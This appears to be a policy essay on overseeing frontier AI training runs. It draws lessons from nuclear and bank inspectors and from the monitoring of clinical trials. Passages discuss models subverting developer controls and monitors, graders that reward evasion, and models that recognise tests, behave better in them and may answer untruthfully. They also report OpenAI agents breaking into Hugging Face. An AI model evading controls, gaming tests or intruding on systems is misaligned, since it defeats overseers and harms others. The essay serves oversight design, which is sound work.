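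Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They need quite different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could falsify it | What an evaluator would need to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer | A grader that awarded points for getting round a control | Access to the tasks, graders and rewards from every stage |
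| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | A confirmed attempt during a test | Good reason to think the model did not behave better because it recognised the test |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt in the logs | Complete logs and a reliable way to recognise an attempt |
| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | Planted examples that the monitors miss | Examples as subtle as a capable model's own reasoning |

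An evaluator with narrow access can sometimes disprove a claim but can rarely verify one. Suppose a run uses 1,000 graders, five of which reward the model for evading its controls. An evaluator who inspects 100 graders chosen at random has a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. Finding one would disprove a claim that no grader rewards evasion. Finding none would leave that claim almost as doubtful as before, and would be even weaker evidence if the developer had chosen the 100. The dispute over "one part of one model's training" matters so much for Apollo's project because, with that access, Apollo might find a fault in OpenAI's training but could not show that there were none.

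The third claim is the hardest to verify because of the word "never". The evaluator has to know that the logs cover every internal use of the model, including use by small research teams and by other agents. A developer could make the claim easier to verify by limiting it to, for example, all agent activity that its central monitoring system recorded in October, but the claim would then be less informative.

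Written claims help a regulator because they replace vague assurances such as "we take alignment seriously" with statements that can turn out to be false and that the developer is responsible for. But evaluators may concentrate on the claims the developer chose and overlook a danger it made no claim about. Apollo partly avoids this by naming four claims that every developer must support, but they cover only subversion. A regulator could write its own list into the licence, add claims about compute, data and dangerous capabilities, and leave evaluators some time to investigate whatever worries them.

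### If the evaluator were a public official

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have only the access that each company agreed to give them. Amodei wants the law to require such access, which could go to private evaluators, government inspectors or both. Officials would have several powers that a contract doesn't provide.

A legal right of entry would remove the negotiation that has divided Apollo and OpenAI. Nuclear power offers a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and for decades its regulations have required operators to give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees. However, the US Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant when the owner refuses them entry, though it has made exceptions for closely regulated businesses such as gun dealers. Making inspection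 a condition of the licence from the start would probably avoid most legal disputes over entry.

The right of access would have to cover computer systems as well as buildings, because an inspector on site can do little without being able to open the job scheduler, the checkpoint store and the incident log. The safest access would be read-only, through the developer's own machines, with a record of everything the inspector opened. The developer could use that record to investigate a leak, but it would also learn what the inspector was interested in, so the authority might want to keep the record itself.

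Binding inspectors to secrecy would weaken a company's case for withholding evidence from them. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for US federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Anthropic could still argue that METR's evidence was too sensitive for the public, but it would have no good reason to keep it from an official with the right clearance. The authority, not the company, would then decide what to publish. The authority would also become a target for spies, because it would hold notes on the methods of several leading developers, which would be worth more than notes on one.

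The power to compel answers might make the most difference. An official could demand the records behind an employee's remark instead of waiting for the company to confirm it. In the United States, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal official on a matter within that official's authority can go to prison for up to five years. An employee may refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but a company has no such privilege and must produce its documents. The law should also let employees speak to an inspector without telling their managers. Under Apollo's current terms, the employees with the most worrying information may have to wait for OpenAI's permission to share it.

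Inspectors would need technical skill as well as legal powers. Faisal reports that OpenAI opposes government-led oversight partly because it thinks the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. Only 30 inspectors would be needed to place six at each of five companies. At $500,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $15 million, or 15 per cent of the annual budget that the draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI. Finding 30 people who can read a reinforcement learning log and are willing to work for the government would be harder, especially as ordinary federal salaries are far below what the companies pay. An authority could begin by appointing people from METR, Apollo and similar groups and giving them official powers for the length of an inspection, much as the European Commission may already appoint outside experts.

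Karpf's worry that evaluators will end up working for the developer also applies to officials, who can grow too close to the people they supervise. Bank supervisors, who have all the powers just described, have had this problem. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures before the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job.

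Private evaluators have some protection against this that officials lack, because they can publish and their reputation depends on being willing to criticise. Apollo complained about OpenAI within three weeks of announcing the pilot, at some risk to its access. A government inspector bound by secrecy might have raised the same complaint in a memo that nobody outside the agency read. The inspector's superiors could also be under political pressure to leave a successful company alone, or to make trouble for one that had displeased the White House. An authority that uses its own inspectors should therefore let private evaluators continue, with the same legal access and a right to publish that the developer cannot veto.

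Regulators usually try to keep inspectors from growing too close to a company by rotating them and restricting when they can take a job there. For many years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have recently supervised. Seven years would be far too long in AI, where friendships form and job offers arrive much faster, but an inspector who left after three months would barely have learned the company's systems. An authority could post inspectors for overlapping terms of about a year, so that each newcomer learns the systems from a colleague who is about to leave.

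## How clinical trials are monitored and which parts transfer

Drug regulators also have to judge a product on evidence from its maker. A drug company designs and pays for the trials of its new medicine and analyses the results, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how much of that work to check. Some writers want a similar agency for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites an earlier paper by Carpenter and Ezell called "An FDA for AI", recommends "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier models. Four of its recommendations are steps for governments to take before they introduce such regulation.

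Clinical trials offer unusually good evidence about inspection, because researchers have randomly assigned hospitals to heavier or lighter monitoring and compared the results.

### The checks on a US drug trial

The company responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, must apply to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people. According to *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, the application covers the study plan, the qualifications of the staff and the protection of participants. The sponsor may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The sponsor therefore doesn't need explicit approval to start, whereas a developer that needed a training licence would have to wait for a decision. The sponsor does need the FDA's explicit approval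 later, to sell the drug.

A clinical hold can also suspend a trial that is already running. The FDA may order one by telephone, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days, and the sponsor can't resume until the agency agrees.

The study plan, or protocol, specifies who may take part, what dose they get and what doctors will measure. It also specifies the primary endpoint, the one outcome used to judge whether the drug worked, such as survival after a year. The sponsor can amend the protocol during the trial. If a change would significantly affect patients' safety, the sponsor must first file the amendment with the FDA and get an ethics committee's approval, but it doesn't have to wait another 30 days. If the change is needed to protect patients from immediate danger, the sponsor may make it at once and report it afterwards.

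Most trials take place at many hospitals and clinics, which the FDA calls sites. The sponsor sends monitors to visit them. Monitors spend much of their time on source data verification, which means comparing the figures a site reported with the patients' medical records. If a patient's medical record gives a blood pressure of 150 and the trial's form says 105, the monitor asks the site to correct the form.

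FDA rules also require an audit trail for electronic records. The computer logs who entered or changed each value and when, and a change must leave the old value readable. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* used audit logs, together with monitors' reports and other notes, to work out which changes to a trial's main results came from source checking and which came from other work done at the same time.

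Many large trials have an independent committee that reviews the results before the trial ends. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is taking the drug or a placebo, but the committee can find out. Under the protocol for an HIV trial, *Triggered Escalating Real-Time Adherence Intervention to Promote Rapid HIV Viral Suppression*, such a committee meets at planned points and may recommend that the study continue, change or stop. The sponsor usually makes the final decision.

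Such a committee needs strict rules for stopping early, because each extra look at the data raises the risk of seeing an effect that isn't there. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a committee tests the results five times at even intervals, each time accepting a 5 per cent risk of error. The risk that at least one test wrongly shows an effect is about 14 per cent. So before the trial starts, statisticians set a much stricter threshold for the early looks.

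Finally, FDA inspectors visit some of the sites, read the patient files and compare them with the data the sponsor submitted.

Most of these practices follow a guideline on good clinical practice from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which revised it in 2025. *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* (Kim and Livornese, 2025) reports that the ICH published the new version, E6(R3), on 6 January, and that the EU's medicines agency adopted it with effect from 23 July. The FDA followed on 9 September. *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (Bieze, 2025) notes that the guideline isn't legally binding in the United States, unlike the FDA's own regulations on applications and holds.

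The FDA says the revision stresses "quality-by-design, proportionality, and risk-based approaches". A sponsor should design the trial so that serious mistakes are unlikely, then focus monitoring on errors that could hurt patients or distort the result. This is a deliberate move away from checking everything, and a fair amount of evidence supports it.

### How often the FDA inspects and what it finds

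The inspector general estimated that the FDA inspected about 1 per cent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. It had to estimate because the agency had no list of all ongoing trials or their sites. Three-quarters of the FDA's inspections were routine ones, which generally looked at trials that had already finished. When inspectors verified the data behind an application to sell a drug, they usually did so two to three years after the trial had ended. The same office later found that the FDA inspected fewer than 1 per cent of foreign sites, according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* (2010).

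The FDA disputed the 2007 report's emphasis more than its numbers. The agency saw its review of the protocol before a trial begins as the most important protection for patients, and inspections as only one part of the system.

Inspections have since become more frequent. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports around 650 in the 2021 fiscal year, during the pandemic, and more than 1,000 in 2024. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 1,076 inspections, including 609 of clinical investigators, the doctors who run trial sites. The FDA doesn't give the number of sites, so nobody can use these figures to update the 1 per cent estimate.

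*Comparison of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Processes for Marketing Applications* examined 55 applications for drug approval that both the FDA and its European counterpart had inspected between 2009 and 2015. The FDA visited a median of four clinical investigators per application, and the European agency visited a median of two. If one of a trial's 100 sites were fraudulent, four visits chosen at random would have a 4 per cent chance of including it.

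Routine inspections rarely find very serious problems. McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, studied 2,836 of them from 2017 to 2023. Only nine, or 0.3 per cent, received the FDA's most serious classification, which leads to official action. The researchers, who work for the FDA, say that most official action comes from inspections prompted by a complaint or a suspected problem. The FDA normally announces routine inspections in advance, but not these.

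A rate of 0.3 per cent doesn't show whether nearly all sites behave well or whether announced visits to a few of them miss most misconduct. FDA inspectors and the reviewers at headquarters often disagreed about what was serious. The inspectors recommended official action 26 times, and the reviewers agreed in only eight of those cases. An AI authority would need worked examples of serious violations before it began inspections.

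### What source checking changes

Monitors see far more of a trial than the FDA does, and their work is expensive. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that site visits devoted mainly to source checking take up to a quarter of a trial's budget. In the paper's sample of 1,168 completed studies, sites or sponsors corrected 3.7 per cent of the data after its first entry, by any method. Source checking accounted for corrections to a median of 1.1 per cent of the data.

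Most of the authors worked for drug companies, which would save money if regulators accepted less checking, and another group worked for a firm that sells trial software. But independent evidence is consistent with their findings. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* compared fully checked with unchecked data from 533 patients at 75 British centres. According to Sheetz and colleagues, the errors were mostly random copying mistakes and did not change the trial's main conclusions. The full check also missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

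Source checking may do more good by finding unreported adverse events, which are any medical problems patients have during a trial, whether or not the drug caused them. Sheetz and colleagues found that sites entered 7.5 per cent of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8 per cent within a week, which suggests that the checks prompted many of those reports. For serious events the figures were only 1.7 and 3.6 per cent. Some of these entries would have arrived late anyway, for instance because a laboratory was slow.

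The researchers distinguish between missing results that the protocol schedules and unreported events that it doesn't, a distinction that applies equally well to a training run. If the protocol schedules a blood test for week four, a computer can detect remotely that the result is missing. A headache isn't scheduled, so if it goes unreported, the record is incomplete and someone usually has to read the original file to find the omission.

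A later review, *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, found no study that measured how accurate source checking is in absolute terms, so sponsors that cut back on it don't know how many critical errors they will miss.

### Experiments on monitoring

The best evidence comes from experiments that assign sites to different kinds of monitoring. The German ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), compared two kinds at 213 sites from 11 academic trials. At 104 sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient. At the other 109, they made fewer visits, checked every patient's consent but other key data for only some patients, and paid more attention to sites that seemed to have problems. Independent auditors who didn't know how each site had been monitored then searched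 the files for major violations, such as a missing consent or an unreported serious event.

The two groups had almost the same results, although the intensive monitors spent 2.7 times as long on site. Both kinds of monitoring left more uncorrected than the researchers expected. They had planned for major violations in 5 to 10 per cent of patients, but the auditors found them in 996 of 1,618, or 62 per cent. The share ranged from 18 to 99 per cent across trials. Brosteanu and colleagues suspect that some protocols contained complicated or needlessly specific rules that sites were bound to break, and conclude that no monitoring can repair a badly designed trial.

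A French study called OPTIMON made a similar comparison. The Cochrane review *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* pooled two large studies of this type and found that the risk of a major violation was 1.03 times as high with lighter monitoring. The reviewers had moderate confidence that lighter monitoring is no worse, though the 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.33 allows for a modest difference in either direction.

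Stopping visits altogether lets more problems go unnoticed. In an experiment within START, a large HIV trial, some sites had a yearly visit from monitors while others had only local checks and statistical monitoring from a central office. Monitoring uncovered major or critical problems in 6.4 per cent of participants at the visited sites and 3.8 per cent at the rest. The visits cost about $2 million extra. According to Cochrane, none of the problems missed without visits had a serious effect on patients' safety or the trial's results.

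Central statistical monitoring compares sites with one another to find unusual data. Monitors are likely to visit a site whose patients have suspiciously similar blood pressures or hardly any side effects. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes the evidence for this method as stronger than the evidence for some other types of monitoring. It is less certain whether the method sends monitors to the right sites. Cochrane found that visits triggered by central monitoring might uncover more problems than regular visits, but the confidence interval ran from half as many to more than six times as many.

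These experiments give an AI company little basis for requesting light inspection. ADAMON excluded trials in its highest risk class, for which the researchers' own risk-based plan required almost as much monitoring as the intensive plan. The study supports choosing what to check, but a frontier training run would be unlikely to qualify for the reduced monitoring.

### Fraud and the people who noticed it

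All these experiments concerned ordinary site errors, which are generally unintentional. Fraud can get past the same checks, as it did in a safety study of the antibiotic Ketek. The drug company Aventis began the study in 2001 and recruited more than 24,000 patients through some 1,800 doctors. Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled about 400 of them, more than any other doctor.

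A monitor who visited Campbell's clinic in early 2002 was suspicious because no patient had dropped out and another doctor in the same small city had enrolled only 12. The monitor worked for the contractor running the study. Both the contractor and Aventis heard about the concerns, but Aventis still submitted the data to the FDA. In October, FDA inspectors went to the clinic because it had the most patients, and discovered that Campbell had invented many of them. She pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 57-month prison sentence.

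If the FDA had picked four of the 1,800 doctors to visit at random, it would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of including her. It found the fraud because it looked first where the numbers were most unusual. The agency could have found the fraud months earlier if the monitor had reported to it as well as to the companies.

Insiders sometimes go directly to the regulator. Brook Jackson was a regional director at Ventavia, a contractor that ran several Texas sites in Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial. In an account published by The BMJ, she alleged that the company had falsified data, revealed to staff which patients had received the vaccine, and been slow to follow up on side effects. After raising the problems repeatedly inside Ventavia, she complained to the FDA, and Ventavia fired her. The alleged fraud has not been proven. Science-Based Medicine's *What the heck happened to The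 BMJ* accepts that the sites may have had significant problems, but objects that The BMJ cast doubt on the entire trial in an article about three sites.

### From a trial to a training run

The pairings below roughly match parts of a clinical trial to parts of a training run. They are suggestions and don't come from *Certified Safe*.

| Clinical trial | Training run | What is different |
|---|---|---|
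| Application and 30-day wait | Application before pretraining | The authority can test only the previous model |
| Protocol | Training plan filed with the authority | Developers improvise more, especially in post-training |
| Amendment | Report of a change during the run | Changes are far more frequent |
| Medical records | Scheduler logs, checkpoints and scored attempts | The developer creates and keeps all of them |
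| Audit trail | Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed | Very little |
| Interim committee | Independent review of checkpoints | There is no comparison group |
| Report of a serious side effect | Incident report | Harm can spread beyond the test within days |
| Clinical hold | Order to pause | Other models can use the idle chips |
| Site inspection | Inspection at the developer | It has to happen during the run to be of much use |

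A filed training plan could state the compute for each stage, the data sources, the graders, the loss the developer expects and the tests it will run. Inspectors could then compare the plan with the logs. The violations in ADAMON are a warning against making the plan too detailed. If a licence fixed the exact order of every reinforcement learning task, the developer would soon break it for good reasons, and an inspector would have trouble picking out any deviation that mattered.

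The FDA's treatment of protocol amendments suggests a way to handle changes during a training run. A developer that sees its model attacking another company's systems should stop the attack immediately and report it afterwards. It should file a notice before adding a new data source, changing what a grader rewards, or training well beyond the planned compute. Routine repairs need only an entry in the log, because there would be too many to report individually. At one hardware failure every half hour, a 70-day run on 100,000 chips would have more than 3,300 of them.

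Audit trails transfer most easily, because the developer already keeps most of the information. It can log each change to the code, data mixture or settings with a time and a name, and send a hash of the log to the authority every day. The rule should also require a reason for important changes, as Apollo Research has proposed for changes that respond to misbehaviour.

An interim committee for a training run would examine checkpoints at agreed stages and have access to tests that the developer's staff hadn't seen. It should report to the authority as well as the company, which would avoid the weakness in the Ketek study. It would also need thresholds set in advance, because repeated reviews raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of six reviews had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a developer that had done nothing wrong would face a 26 per cent chance of at least one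 unnecessary pause. The committee must be able to pause a run on weaker evidence than it would need to stop it permanently, because it can use the pause to repeat the test.

Reporting deadlines transfer less well. In a drug trial, the sponsor must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of determining that it must be reported, or within seven days of first learning of it if the effect is fatal or life-threatening. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Counting from the alert, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in, and a seven-day deadline on 4 July, early enough for someone outside the company to ask what the agents were doing.

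Sponsors' spending on monitoring is also a useful comparison when developers object to the expense of inspection. A quarter of a $50 million training run is $12.5 million, which would pay to re-run 2,500 of the 10,000 segments in the earlier example. Nobody needs to spend that much on re-running, especially given what Sheetz and colleagues found about blanket checks, but the 1 per cent overhead that Shavit expects developers to accept readily is low by the drug industry's standards.

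### Where the comparison fails

In a clinical trial, the hospital and the sponsor keep separate records. The hospital keeps a patient's file to treat the patient, and would keep it without the trial. The sponsor usually can't rewrite that file, so comparing it with the sponsor's records is informative, even though the sponsor pays the hospital and, as the Ketek study showed, the hospital's doctor may be lying. In a training run, the developer writes both the logs and the summary of them, so if the two agree, an inspector still doesn't know whether the logs are accurate. Cloud and electricity bills come from outside the developer, but they don't record how the model behaved.

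An inspector also cannot rely much on comparisons between sites. In a clinical trial, a fraudulent clinic looks odd beside 99 honest ones following the same protocol. But only about five companies train frontier models, and each does it differently, so an unusual loss curve may be a sign of deception or of a better method. Within a single run, an inspector could look for outliers among the thousands of chips doing similar work, but the same company controls them all.

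A register of training runs would also be harder to keep complete than a register of clinical trials. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to enter most trials beyond the earliest stage in a public register. Sponsors have little reason to conduct a trial in secret, because they need the results to get the drug approved. They are usually tempted instead to hide a trial that went badly. A secret training run, however, is useful to its developer straight away, since employees can use the model without outside approval. A register of training runs would therefore need checks on chips and computing that a trial register can do without.

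The primary endpoint has no real equivalent for a frontier model. A trial tests whether one drug helps people with one condition, and everyone agrees beforehand what would count as an answer. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Each has a stated medical purpose, so it is easier to judge than a frontier model, which has no single purpose and may turn out to have a dangerous ability that nobody listed. The search for side effects is a better guide, because doctors in a trial record whatever goes wrong, including problems they did not expect. But it depends on people noticing an event and deciding to write it down, a weakness that Sheetz and colleagues measured.

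In most trials, researchers also give a placebo or an existing treatment to a second group of patients, so that they can tell the drug's effects from what would have happened anyway. Developers seldom train a frontier model twice, so inspectors usually lack this comparison. If a model starts deceiving its grader after an engineer changes the data, the inspector can't compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the old data unless the developer repeats part of the run from an earlier checkpoint.

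Trials also tend to be slower than training runs. A trial often lasts for years, so a monitor who visits annually sees it several times. A single annual visit on a random date would have a 19 per cent chance of falling within a 70-day training run. An inspection two or three years after the run, like the FDA's checks of data in the early 2000s, might still lead to a fine, but the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The FDA's 30-day wait is also long compared with such a run, though the developer could avoid most of the delay by applying while still preparing the data and the chips.

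The last difference is that some models can recognise a test and behave better in it. A drug that damages the liver will do so whether or not the patient is in a trial. People do respond to being studied, and researchers deal with this by not telling patients which treatment they are getting. With a model, an evaluator would have to hide that there was a test at all. Researchers sometimes check whether blinding worked by asking patients to guess which treatment they got. Needham and colleagues similarly asked models whether an interaction was a test, but a model that behaves differently in tests might not answer truthfully.
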